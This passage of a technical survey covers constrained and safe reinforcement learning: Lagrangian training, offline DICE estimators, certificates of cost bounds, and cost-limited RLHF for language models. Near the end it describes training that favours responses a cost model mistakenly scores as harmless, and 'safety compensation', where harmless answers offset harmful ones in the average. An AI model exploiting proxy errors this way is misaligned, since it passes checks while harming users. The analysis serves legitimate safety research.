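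Many of these excesses were small, such as 25.35 against a limit of 25, but in one navigation task with a limit of 10, the PID version's mean cost was 27.47. Training with a fixed multiplier, chosen for each limit after a sweep over 25 values, also exceeded the limit in 7 of 16 settings. Costs varied widely between seeds as well. On one task with a limit of 25, the PID version's mean cost was 16.76 with a standard deviation of 28.28, so some individual networks probably exceeded the limit even though the average did not. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train against stricter limits for this reason.

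A cost limit of zero is harder still. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that the multiplier can then only rise, because measured cost is never below zero. The Slater condition fails for the same reason, so the zero-duality-gap theorem doesn't apply. SB-TRPO drops the multiplier and instead requires each update to achieve a fixed share, here 75%, of the largest cost reduction possible in one small step. The rest of the step can go towards reward. They prove that exact updates converge to zero cost in finite MDPs if a zero-cost policy exists. The neural-network version approximates these updates with gradients and has only a local guarantee.

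The comparison covered eleven methods on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 20 million training steps each. The table shows the share of episodes near the end of training that had no violations.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | SB-TRPO | Best of the eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 86% | 99% | 99% |
| Point Push | 59% | 79% | 84% |
| Car Push | 65% | 71% | 93% |
| Point Goal | 47% | 68% | 88% |
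| Car Goal | 45% | 66% | 89% |
| Hopper Velocity | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| Swimmer Velocity | 57% | 98% | 99% |

On the four Push and Goal tasks, the methods with the fewest violations had negative average rewards, so they were safe partly because they did little of the task. No method came close to 100%. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noisy gradients hinder all the methods, and recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

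Both sets of figures come from training, while the policy was still changing. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) separately tests trained PPO-Lagrangian policies on a car task from another simulator, Bullet Safety-Gym. Three seeds at two training lengths gave six policies, each tested for 200 episodes. The cost exceeded the limit in 20.8% of episodes and was more than four times the limit in 13.2%. Those worst episodes alone add more than half the limit to the mean cost. Because most episodes complied, someone who watched only a handful could easily have missed the problem. Adding safety signals from a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, made no detectable difference on this task.

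### Rewriting the problem for logged data

If trial and error is too dangerous, the learner may have only a log of past behaviour. DICE (distribution correction estimation) methods adapt the occupancy LP to this case. CoinDICE, described earlier, evaluates a given policy, while *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) finds a policy under cost limits.

As in CoinDICE, write the unknown occupancy as x(s, a) = τ(s, a) q(s, a), where q(s, a) is the share of records with state s and action a. Attaching V to the flow constraints and λ to the cost limit gives the Lagrangian

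E_log[ τ(s, a) e(s, a) − α f(τ(s, a)) ] + (1 − γ) E_start[V(s₀)] + λd,

where

e(s, a) = r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s).

The function f penalises ratios far from 1, and α sets how strongly. This keeps the new policy close to the logged behaviour, where there is data to support the estimates. The learner can estimate every term from the log without knowing the transition probabilities.

For fixed V and λ, the best ratio has a simple formula. With f(τ) = (τ − 1)²/2, it is

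τ(s, a) = max(0, 1 + e(s, a)/α).

Actions that do better than V predicts get a ratio above 1, and sufficiently bad ones get 0. Substituting this formula leaves a convex minimisation over V and λ. If V is a neural network, the problem is no longer convex in the network's weights. Using a single recorded next state instead of the expectation also introduces bias when transitions are random.

With finitely many states and actions, x = τq gives the policy in the usual way. With continuous actions, a second network learns to imitate the logged actions, with each record weighted by τ. This adds another source of error, because the learned policy's occupancy measure may differ from the one τ describes.

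*The Power of Duality Principle in Offline Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) proves guarantees for a finite list of states, each with its own ratios, but not for neural networks. It considers long-run averages without cost limits and allows a small violation of the estimated flow constraints. It bounds the error in the reported reward by the flow residual times a measure of how slowly the process settles. The lost reward shrinks as 1/√n for n records, provided the log covers what an optimal policy does.

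### Adding a margin for cost

A simple version of COptiDICE requires the estimated cost, the average of τc over the log, to stay within the limit. In tests, the resulting policies often violated the limit. An error that shifts the estimated reward of every action equally doesn't change which action looks best, but the same error in the cost estimate can make a policy that exceeds the limit appear to comply.

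The full method therefore limits an upper estimate of the cost, which comes from the worst reweighting of the records within a permitted distance, as in CoinDICE. Unlike CoinDICE, it already has τ at this point and doesn't have to solve for it. On small random problems with a cost limit of 0.1, Lee and colleagues also tried logs from a policy whose cost was 0.11. Because that policy broke the limit, staying close to its logs risked breaking the limit too, and only the version with the upper estimate generally met it.

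The upper estimate has no fixed confidence level, because COptiDICE treats the permitted distance as a setting to tune. The practical algorithm also takes the logarithm of an average over a small batch of records. The logarithm is concave, so this makes the upper estimate too low on average, which is the unsafe direction. Larger batches reduce this error.

### Ratios that give the wrong cost

Later DICE methods got better rewards by changing how they train V. The exact gradient accounts for V(s) appearing both as the current state's value and as the next state's value in other records. A semi-gradient method treats the next state's value as a fixed target, which makes training more stable. These methods also usually take their starting states from the log.

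Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this changes what τ means. With the exact gradient, setting the derivative with respect to V(s) to zero gives the flow constraint for s. With the semi-gradient, it gives

Σₐ π_log(a | s) τ(s, a) = 1,

where π_log is the policy behind the log. This equation makes τ a ratio of action probabilities within each state, with no correction for how often the new policy visits that state.

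Suppose the machine's log comes from a policy that tosses a fair coin between careful and fast, and the learned policy is "always fast".

| Action | Share of the log | Ratio of action probabilities | Ratio of occupancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.459 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast | 0.459 | 2 | 1.847 |
| Repair | 0.083 | 1 | 1.847 |
| Estimated repair cost | | 0.083 | 0.153 |

Repair is the only option when the machine is broken, so its ratio of action probabilities is 1. The cost estimate is therefore the share of repairs in the log, 0.083, which is within the limit of 0.09, but the true cost is 0.153. An algorithm that used this estimate would reduce the multiplier and train an even less cautious policy.

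Semi-gradient methods still produce good policies, because imitation needs only the relative weights of actions within each state. The error shows up only when someone uses τ to estimate a total. Kim and colleagues add that exact DICE methods can give every action in a state a ratio of 0, which leaves the policy undefined there, while the semi-gradient version always gives at least one action a nonzero ratio.

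### The 2025 repair

Kim and colleagues keep the semi-gradient ratio and multiply it by a second ratio that depends only on the state. The flow constraints determine this second ratio uniquely once the policy is fixed. For the machine, the second ratio is 0.924 in the working state and 1.847 in the broken state. Multiplying the two ratios gives the last column of the table. Their algorithm, CORSDICE, uses the corrected cost to update λ.

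The correction made estimates of total reward much more accurate on three simulated walking and running tasks:

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-gradient ratio alone | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| With the state correction | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |

The figures are root mean square errors. The remaining errors come from the networks and the finite log, and the method does not bound them.

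The main test used DSRL, a benchmark of logged data for 38 robot and driving tasks, with five seeds and 20 runs per seed. CORSDICE had a mean cost below the limit on all 38 tasks, while COptiDICE exceeded it on 25. COptiDICE's upper estimate allows for a limited reweighting of the log, but not for errors in the networks that estimate τ or imitate the policy. CORSDICE's average reward was somewhat lower than COptiDICE's in each of the benchmark's three groups. In a second test with tighter limits, a version of CORSDICE with a more expressive policy network and an existing method, FISOR, both stayed within the limits on all 26 tasks.

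This is the best record among the methods here, but a mean cost below the limit over 100 runs doesn't prove compliance. If the cost of a run has a standard deviation of half the limit, the mean of 100 independent runs has a standard error of 5% of the limit. The mean must then be below about 92% of the limit for the 95% upper confidence bound to be within the limit. Eight of the 38 means are above that threshold. Runs from the same seed also share a network, so 100 runs provide less information about the training method than 100 separately trained networks would.

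### What can still be checked afterwards

Once training ends, the operator can freeze the weights and test that network. The test should use the same rule for choosing actions as the deployed system, with the number of episodes fixed in advance. Benchmark averages over five or ten seeds can't replace this test, because each seed produces a different network and the operator deploys only one. If the operator tests ten networks and picks the one with the lowest measured cost, that network needs a fresh test, because lucky errors may have made its cost look lower than it is, as explained earlier.

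The number of episodes needed depends on the claim. A run of 299 episodes without a violation is enough to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of episodes exceed the limit. One network's measured rate of 20.8% over 200 episodes has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way.

Estimating the mean cost can take far more episodes. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps that each cost 0 or 1, and the operator wants the mean to within 5. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 60,000 episodes, or 60 million steps, which is more than Wagner and colleagues or Spoor and colleagues used to train each network. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, the usual normal approximation requires only about 100 episodes. But the approximation relies on the sample including a representative number of rare, very high-cost episodes, which 100 episodes may easily miss.

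The other option is to find a cost bound function W for the frozen network. As before, the proof doesn't depend on how training went, and W can itself be a neural network trained alongside the policy. The inequality for W is hard to check because it contains one or two neural networks and has to hold for infinitely many states.

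## Can certificates be computed for continuous, high-dimensional states?

One formula can sometimes settle infinitely many inequalities at once. Suppose a trolley on a track has position s between −1 and 1. At each step its controller halves the distance to the middle, and then a gust pushes the trolley 0.5 to the left or right with equal probability. Each step costs s², and γ = 0.9. Try the cost bound function W(s) = 2.93 + 1.3s². The expected next value of s² is 0.25s² + 0.25, so the slack in the inequality for W is

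W(s) − s² − 0.9 E[W(s′)] = 0.0005 + 0.0075s².

The slack is positive for every s, so W is valid at every point of the track. Starting from the middle, the normalised cost is therefore at most 0.293, compared with a true value of 0.290.

Harder problems need a systematic way to find and check W. Researchers have done this by dividing the states into cells, restricting W to polynomials, or training a neural network.

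### The infinite-dimensional program

With continuous states, the occupancy measure can't be a list with one number per state. It assigns a share of time to each region instead. The trolley, for example, spends 40.5% of the discounted time more than 0.5 away from the middle. Sums become integrals, and there is one flow constraint for every region B:

x(B) = (1 − γ) μ(B) + γ ∫ P(B | s, a) dx(s, a),

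where x(B) is the share of time in B. The occupancy LP now has an unknown measure, and the value LP an unknown function with an inequality at every point.

Weak duality still holds for bounded functions, but strong duality needs extra conditions. In *The Linear Programming Approach*, Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre distinguish two properties that always occur together in finite programs with an optimum. The first is that the primal and dual programs have the same value, so there is no duality gap, and the second is that some measure or function attains that value. The first is nearly enough for a certificate, because without a gap some function proves a bound as close to the optimum as the operator likes, even if no function proves the optimum itself.

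*Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Saldi, 2018) gives conditions under which discounted problems with cost limits have no duality gap and have an optimal occupancy measure, which gives a policy in the usual way. The state and action sets must be compact (closed and bounded, in the usual case), the costs must be continuous, the transition probabilities must vary continuously with the state and action, and some policy must stay strictly below every cost limit.

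A computer can still only solve a finite problem. Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre get one by combining the constraints into finitely many, relaxing them from equations to inequalities, and restricting the measure to finitely many variables. They note that although the values converge to the true optimum, this alone doesn't produce good policies. *From Infinite to Finite Programs* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and colleagues, 2017) instead restricts the function to a combination of features with limited weights, and derives explicit error bounds. One of its methods then samples the inequalities, which leaves the same gap in a proof as it did for finite models.

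### Grids

The most direct approach is to cut the state space into cells and treat each cell as one state. Saldi averages the costs and transition probabilities over each cell. If these vary smoothly enough, the error in the best value is at most a constant times

n^(−1/d),

where n is the number of cells and d the dimension. For the trolley, the constant works out at 14.5, so 1,455 cells guarantee an error of at most 0.01. With the same constant, two dimensions would need 2.1 million cells and three would need 3 billion.

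A policy that meets the limit on the grid may exceed it in the original problem. Saldi therefore solves the grid problem with slightly stricter limits, and proves that with enough cells the resulting policy meets the original limits and is nearly optimal. This result requires smoother transitions, such as those produced by noise with a continuous density, so it doesn't apply to the trolley, which has only two possible gusts. Halving the permitted loss multiplies the number of cells by 64 in six dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve.

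Other methods are sound on any grid, however coarse. For each cell, they use the highest cost in it and, for each transition probability, an interval wide enough to cover its value at every point in the cell. The robust certificates for estimated models apply to the resulting interval MDP. Dividing the trolley's distance from the middle into two equal bands gives a proven upper bound of 0.59 on the normalised cost. Ten bands give about 0.34 and a hundred about 0.295.

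Dividing each dimension into ten cells gives a million cells in six dimensions and a trillion in twelve, while the certifying tools for finite models usually time out above ten million states. Memory is often the first obstacle, because a full transition table has an entry for every pair of cells. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) stores probability intervals separately for each coordinate of the next state. With eight cells per dimension in six dimensions, a full table would have 69 billion entries per action, compared with 13 million for the separate tables. The largest test cases were linear systems with six dimensions (262,144 cells) and seven (2,097,152 cells), both without control inputs and checked for safety over ten steps. The seven-dimensional case used about 30,000 times less memory than with an earlier tool. The largest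 case with a choice of action had four dimensions and 192,000 cells. Computing the probabilities still takes time that grows roughly with the square of the number of cells.

*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) builds such tables from recorded transitions when the dynamics are unknown. On a four-dimensional robot, the separate tables took 3.4 GB instead of 80 GB. Across five benchmarks, the proved probability of success rose by up to 25 percentage points. The method needs a lot of data. Their pendulum has 40,000 cells and three inputs, so 1,000 samples for each combination of cell and input requires 120 million transitions, and the largest setting, 25,000 samples, requires 3 billion.

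*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) tightens the bounds differently. Its model gives a fixed probability to a cluster of cells and lets an adversary choose the cell within the cluster. This can also save time, because finding the worst case no longer requires solving a linear program. None of these methods removes the exponential growth in the number of cells.

### Polynomials

The trolley's proof worked because its slack was visibly non-negative. Sum-of-squares methods automate this for systems whose dynamics and costs are polynomials:

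1. Write W as a polynomial with unknown coefficients.
2. Substitute the dynamics and average over the noise. The slack is then a polynomial whose coefficients are linear in the unknowns.
3. Require the slack to equal zᵀQz, where z lists all products of the variables up to degree k and Q is a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning that zᵀQz is never negative.
4. Minimise W at the starting state.

This is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that generalises linear programming. A positive semidefinite Q makes zᵀQz a sum of squares. If the inequality has to hold only in a bounded region, such as the track, the slack may also contain a sum of squares multiplied by a polynomial that is non-negative there, such as 1 − s².

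Every W found this way is a valid cost bound function, whatever the degree, though a low degree can make the bound loose or leave the program without a solution. The method can also miss a valid W, because some polynomials are non-negative everywhere without being sums of squares. Solvers round, so the identity in step 3 holds only approximately. Leaving a little margin, such as using 2.93 for the trolley instead of the optimal 2.903, lets a checker confirm the result in exact fractions.

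The dual program describes the occupancy measure by its moments, the averages of s, s², s³ and so on. *Nonlinear optimal control via occupation measures and LMI-relaxations* shows how the infinite program turns into linear equations on moments for systems in continuous time. In discrete time, we can test the flow constraints against one product of variables at a time. For the trolley, testing them against s² gives

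y₂ = 0.9 (0.25y₂ + 0.25),

so the second moment y₂ is 0.290, which is also the normalised cost.

The numbers must also be the moments of some measure. The average of any squared polynomial is non-negative, so the moment matrix must be positive semidefinite. The localising matrix accounts for the track's boundary. For example, s⁴ is at most s² on the track, so y₄ can't exceed y₂. The moments of every occupancy measure satisfy these conditions. But the converse generally fails, as *Controller Synthesis for Discrete-time Hybrid Polynomial Systems via Occupation Measures* (2018) notes for the moment matrix, so a list of numbers can satisfy them without being the moments of any measure. As with features, the operator therefore has to check the extracted controller separately, and a polynomial W is the natural certificate. But if no list satisfies both the relaxed program and a cost limit, no policy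 can meet that limit.

Raising the degree tightens the relaxation. *Solving unbounded optimal control problems with the moment-SOS hierarchy* (2025) extends the approach to unbounded controls and proves that its infinite-dimensional programs have the same value as the original control problem.

The cost of a higher degree is matrix size. With n variables, the matrix has C(n + k, k) rows, the number of products of degree at most k:

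| Variables n | k | Rows in the matrix | Coefficients to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 286 | 8,008 |
| 20 | 3 | 1,771 | 230,230 |
| 50 | 4 | 316,251 | 1.9 billion |

A standard interior-point solver also stores a dense matrix with one row per coefficient, which takes about half a gigabyte in the first case and 424 GB in the second. At this degree, the practical limit for a problem without special structure is therefore between ten and twenty variables. Nonlinear dynamics make the problem larger by raising the degree of the slack. If the next state is quadratic in the current one, a W of degree 4 produces a slack of degree 8, which requires k = 4.

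Sparsity can make the matrix much smaller. *Global Extendability of Local Atoms in Sparse Moment Relaxations* (2026) describes two kinds. Correlative sparsity replaces the large matrix with a block for each group of variables that interact, while term sparsity uses the fact that only some products appear. Suppose fifty variables form a chain, and each term of the slack involves at most four neighbours. At k = 4, the matrix with 316,251 rows becomes 47 blocks of 70 rows. A sum of squares within each block still proves that the slack is non-negative, so the bound stays sound, though it may be looser. On the moment side, the solutions for different blocks must be compatible to combine into a solution for the whole problem.

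### Neural certificates

A neural network can represent functions that a low-degree polynomial can't, and training it doesn't require polynomial dynamics. Most work on neural certificates concerns the probability of reaching a target before an unsafe region, without discounting.

Suppose a function V is non-negative, at most 1 at the start and at least 100 in the unsafe region, and its expected next value is never larger than its current value. The average of V then can't rise above 1, so the chance of ever entering the unsafe region is at most 1%. The values of V over time form a supermartingale, and V is also called a barrier function when it is used to keep a system out of an unsafe region. Dividing V by 100 gives a cost bound function with γ = 1 for a cost of 1 on the first entry to the unsafe region.

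Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, added a condition that makes the system reach the target. To prove a success probability of at least p, V must satisfy

- V ≥ 0 everywhere
- V ≤ 1 at every starting state
- V ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state
- outside the target, wherever V ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected next V is at least ε below V, for some fixed ε > 0.

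Like the ranking function for finite models, the steady decrease rules out runs that never enter either region.

For example, a robot stands 1 metre from its goal and 9 metres from a ditch on the other side. Each step takes it 1 metre towards the goal with probability 0.6 and 1 metre away with probability 0.4. Let V be its distance from the goal in metres. V starts at 1, falls by 0.2 per step in expectation and is 10 at the ditch, which proves that the robot reaches the goal before the ditch with probability at least 90%. The steeper function (1.4ⱽ − 1)/0.4 also meets the conditions and is 69.8 at the ditch, which raises the proven bound to 98.6%. The true probability is 99.1%.

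Finding such a function takes a loop between two programs:

1. A learner trains a policy network and a network for V, with a penalty for violating the conditions at a set of sample states.
2. A verifier tests the conditions over the whole state space.
3. If a test fails, the verifier adds the failing states to the learner's set, refines its grid, and the loop repeats.

The verifier in step 2 relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If every state is within τ of a grid point, an expected fall in V of more than τK at the grid points guarantees an expected fall at the states around them. K combines the constants of the dynamics, the policy and V. If these are 2, 5 and 10, K is 10 × (2 × 6 + 1) = 130, so a τ of 0.001 requires an expected fall of more than 0.13 per step at the grid points. The method assumes a compact state space, dynamics with a known Lipschitz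 constant and a known noise distribution.

Žikelić and colleagues briefly trained three policies with PPO and found no certificate for any of them when the policies were held fixed. When the loop could also adjust the policy, it proved 96.7% on one task and 80.9% on another, but still failed on the third.

High probabilities are hard to prove with V directly, because proving 99.9999% requires V to rise from 1 to a million. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) instead trains a network to represent the logarithm of V, and the network's values ranged only from −20 to 75 in the tests. The paper also computes tighter Lipschitz constants, which allow a coarser grid.

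Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, study continuous-time systems and build verification into training. They divide the state space into cells, compute the worst possible violation in each cell, and train the network to reduce the total. When the total reaches zero, the certificate is valid without a separate check, provided the code that computes the bounds is correct. The table shows how far these methods have progressed.

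| Method | Dimensions | Time | Probability proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reach-avoid networks | 2 | Up to 3 hours | 90.4–93.3% |
| Logarithmic networks | 2 | 42–175 seconds | 99.9999% |
| Logarithmic networks | 3 | 7.6 minutes | 99.9999% |
| Logarithmic networks | 4 | 90 minutes, 5 of 10 attempts | 99.99% |
| Training on cell bounds | 5 | 32 hours | 95% |

The five-dimensional system, a standard random process chosen because its dimension is easy to change, needed 342,208 cells. The four-dimensional version needed 61,228 cells and 71 minutes. In a more realistic test, Kong and colleagues trained a controller and a certificate together for three dimensions of a tilt-rotor aircraft's motion. This took 23 hours and proved 95%.

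To handle more dimensions, they replaced the cells with a million random states and adjusted only the last layer of the network, which made the problem a linear program. A ten-dimensional system took 94 seconds, with a stated success probability of 99.9994%. That probability holds only if the conditions also hold in the region the samples may have missed, which is almost certainly at most 0.013% of the volume. In ten dimensions, a cube of that volume spans 41% of the range in every direction. The policy could spend much of its time in such a region, so this result is much weaker than the five-dimensional one.

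Ordinary reinforcement learning may be able to supply candidates for V. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) consider policies that satisfy a requirement with probability 1. In the simplest case, the policy always reaches a goal, and the reward is 1 for each step at the goal and 0 elsewhere. If J(s) is the policy's expected discounted reward from s, with discount factor γ, then 1/(1 − γ) − J(s) falls in expectation by at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) per step until the policy reaches the goal. Here H is an upper limit on the expected time to reach the goal.

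That margin can be small. With γ = 0.99 and H = 100 it is 0.0037, while J can be as large as 100. A learned J would have to be accurate to about 0.0018 in every state for this margin to guarantee a valid certificate. The theory covers continuous states, but Abate and colleagues tested it on finite models, where they could solve for J exactly.

### Images and text

An 84 × 84 greyscale image has 7,056 pixels, so dividing each pixel's range into ten intervals would give 10⁷⁰⁵⁶ cells. A polynomial method with k = 2 would need a matrix with 25 million rows. A neural network can easily assign a number W to an image, but the verifiers above would still have to cover the space of images with cells.

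All three approaches need the probability of each next state, which a faster verifier would not provide. For a pendulum, an engineer can get these probabilities from the equations of motion and measurements of the noise. No comparable equation gives the distribution of the next camera image after a car turns left. A video model can predict plausible images, but a certificate would need a bound on the model's error for every image the car might see, and test results only give an average. A single image may also leave out the speed of other cars or whatever is behind a lorry, so the images don't form an MDP.

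Even stating the safety claim is difficult when the states are images. The unsafe region for a pendulum is a range of angles, but no formula defines the set of images that show a pedestrian in the road.

Text has the same problems in a discrete form. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 pieces. The result of appending words to a text is known exactly, but there are no trusted probabilities for what a person will write in reply. A verifier also can't use smoothness to extend a result from one text to similar texts, as it can between neighbouring grid points, because adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction.

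### Certifying an abstraction

The certificate doesn't have to be a function of pixels. A car's position, speed and heading may be enough to prove that it stays in its lane, and these are few enough variables for a grid or a neural certificate. Such a reduced description is called an abstraction. The grids above are also abstractions, since each cell stands for infinitely many states.

Let h(s) be the abstract state that stands for the full state s, and let W be a cost bound function for the abstract model. The function W(h(s)) is then a candidate for the real system, and it has to satisfy

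W(h(s)) ≥ c(s, a) + γ E[ W(h(s′)) ]

for every full state s and every action a that the controller may take there. This follows from the abstract certificate if the abstract cost is at least the true cost of every full state it stands for, and if the abstract model's set of transition probabilities contains the true ones for each of those states. The controller matters too. If it chooses actions by looking at the whole image, the abstract certificate must cover every action it might take at a given position, speed and heading.

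Nazeri and colleagues prove the condition on transition probabilities for their grids. Each recorded transition shows where one point of a cell went, and the Lipschitz constants limit how far from there any other point of the cell could have gone with the same noise. Each transition therefore gives a range of possible outcomes. The share of these ranges that must land in a given cell is a lower estimate of the transition probability, and the share that could land there is an upper estimate. Statistical intervals around the two estimates cover the transition probability from every point in the starting cell. With 95% confidence, all the intervals hold at once, so any success probability proved on the grid also holds for the real system. The proof requires Lipschitz constants that are known in advance and noise that affects each coordinate independently.

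For a car with a camera, a perception network has to compute h from the image, and neither assumption is available. There is no known limit on how much the network's reading can change between two images taken at the same position. Tests can measure the network's average error, but a low average can still include runs of errors that cause a crash. Suppose the car crashes after three wrong readings in a row, and 1% of readings are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that any three consecutive readings are all wrong is one in a million. If the errors all come from low sun that lasts for many steps, the chance is close to 1%.

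The operator can add the angle of the sun to the abstract state, so that each angle has its own error rate. This helps only if someone has anticipated that the sun's angle matters, and every variable added this way multiplies the number of cells. The operator can instead keep the abstraction small and widen its intervals until they cover the worst conditions. The certificate is then sound if the intervals are wide enough, but it may be too loose to show that the car meets its limit.

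## What can be certified about a language model trained under constraints?

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so writing is a Markov decision process. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the run stops at an end token or a maximum length. The result of adding a token is known exactly.

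Because each state contains the whole text so far, only one path leads to it. The flow constraints then require only that a text's probability equals the probability of the text without its last token, times the probability of that token given the text before it. An occupancy measure is therefore a probability distribution over complete responses for each prompt, and expected reward and expected harm are linear in it.

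A cost bound function would still have to satisfy an inequality for every possible text, so researchers estimate expected harm by sampling responses. The samples come from the real system rather than a simulator, but it remains uncertain which prompts people will send and what counts as harm.

The transition model stops being exact once the language model uses tools or talks to people, because the next state then includes a web page or a person's reply.

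### One multiplier and a closed form

Training usually starts from a reference model and keeps the new model close to it with a penalty of α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If r is helpfulness and c is harm, training maximises expected r minus the penalty, subject to expected c being at most a limit d. This is a convex program because the penalty is convex in the response distribution and the other terms are linear in it.

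For one prompt, let p(y) be the reference model's probability of response y and π(y) the new model's. Fix a multiplier λ and define

q(y) = p(y) exp[(r(y) − λc(y))/α] / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting q gives

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − λc(y) − α ln(π(y)/p(y)) ] = α ln Z − α Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/q(y)).

The last sum is the KL divergence between π and q, which is never negative and is zero only if π = q. So q is the best distribution for this λ, and its value is α ln Z.

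The dual function is the average of α ln Z over prompts, plus λd. As before, it is convex and its slope is d minus the expected harm, so a binary search finds the right multiplier.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a full answer (reward r = 2, harm c = 1) or a cautious one (r = 1, c = 0), and α = 1. With no limit on harm, the best model gives the full answer 73% of the time. If expected harm must be at most 0.1, the odds of a full answer, exp(1 − λ), must fall to 1 to 9, which gives λ = 3.20. Like the entropy bonus described earlier, the penalty for departing from the reference model makes the best distribution unique, so the policy can be determined from the multiplier λ.

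As before, any λ gives an upper bound on what compliant models can achieve. But Z is a sum over all responses, and estimating it from a sample biases the bound downwards, as in COptiDICE. The estimate may therefore not be a valid upper bound.

### Learned cost models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to add a cost limit to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well on a reward model that predicts people's preferences. Crowdworkers marked responses as harmful or harmless across 14 categories, and ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The team used these labels and rankings to train a reward model and a cost model. The cost model's score should be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. The team then trained the language model with PPO-Lagrangian, the primal-dual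 method described earlier.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful before this training and 2.45% harmful after three rounds of it. Researchers wrote new attack prompts before the second and third rounds. The adjustable multiplier gave a better balance than any of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The method covers only single-turn conversations.

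The limit applies to the cost model's score, which is only a prediction of harm. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.8% of test responses correctly. If all its errors were missed harms, about 14% of those responses would be harmful but still pass. Training can make this worse because it favours low-scoring responses, including those that score low by mistake. The human labels were also uncertain, with a 66.5% agreement rate on safety.

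Later work keeps the same basic problem. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take images, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses a familiar limitation of plain primal-dual updates, which converge only on average.

### Finding the multiplier before training

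The closed form makes the primal-dual loop unnecessary. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) first computes λ from 1,000 prompts with 128 reference responses each. It then trains the model once on the combined score, which took about 15 hours on a single GPU.

One test compared the predicted gain in safety score with the measured gain for eight models, each trained with a different multiplier λ. For λ = 0.75, the predicted gain was 2.82 and the 95% confidence interval for the measured gain was 2.49 to 3.07. The prediction fell within the interval for six of the eight models, and the other two were safer than predicted. The predictions were good, but in those six cases the interval also included gains below the prediction, so the test did not confirm that the models met their targets.

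Huang and colleagues also prove that errors in the safety model cause a shortfall of at most the same order. But they measure those errors on the reference model's responses, and training changes which responses are common. With α = 0.1, as in their main experiments, the closed form multiplies the odds between two responses by e²⁰, or about 485 million, if their combined scores differ by 2, so a response too rare to affect the measured error could become common.

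In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the network unchanged. Their method, LARA, finds λ from sampled responses in a similar way. One version then draws N responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc. In tests on two models with 3 billion parameters, the calibrated λ brought the expected cost to the limit, while smaller values of λ left it above the limit.

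The paper treats this λ as exact for choosing the best of N responses, but that procedure does not sample from q. In the example with two answers, choosing the better of two responses gives the full answer whenever both samples are full, which happens 25% of the time and exceeds the 10% limit. With four samples, it happens 6% of the time. The operator therefore has to measure the cost of the actual procedure.

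LARA's error bound is also very loose. If α is 1 and the scores and λ are at most 1 in magnitude, getting the sampling term below 0.1 takes about 240 million responses per prompt.

The choice of judge also matters. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the best-of-N responses barely changed with λ. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scores from the separate reward and cost models, so both ratings may largely have reflected overall quality.

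### When safe answers pay for harmful ones

Suppose a model answers two prompts, and the cost model scores the answers −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0, but the second answer is harmful. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation". It resembles the violations that cancelled between episodes, except that here the scores cancel between prompts. A model can therefore offset a harmful answer to one prompt by making an already harmless refusal to another even more cautious.

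RePO replaces the cost C with max(C, 0), as strong violation does, so that safe answers can't offset harmful ones. The expected value of this new cost is zero only if harmful answers have probability zero. During training, safe answers count only towards helpfulness, while harmful ones also incur a penalty. The penalty's weight can rise up to a cap but never fall.

The table shows the share of safe responses. SACPO is another method that limits average harm.

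| Method | Alpaca-7B, cost model | Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 | Llama3.2-3B, cost model | Llama3.2-3B, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.0% | 23.7% | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | 80.7% | 59.5% | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | 91.5% | 68.6% |

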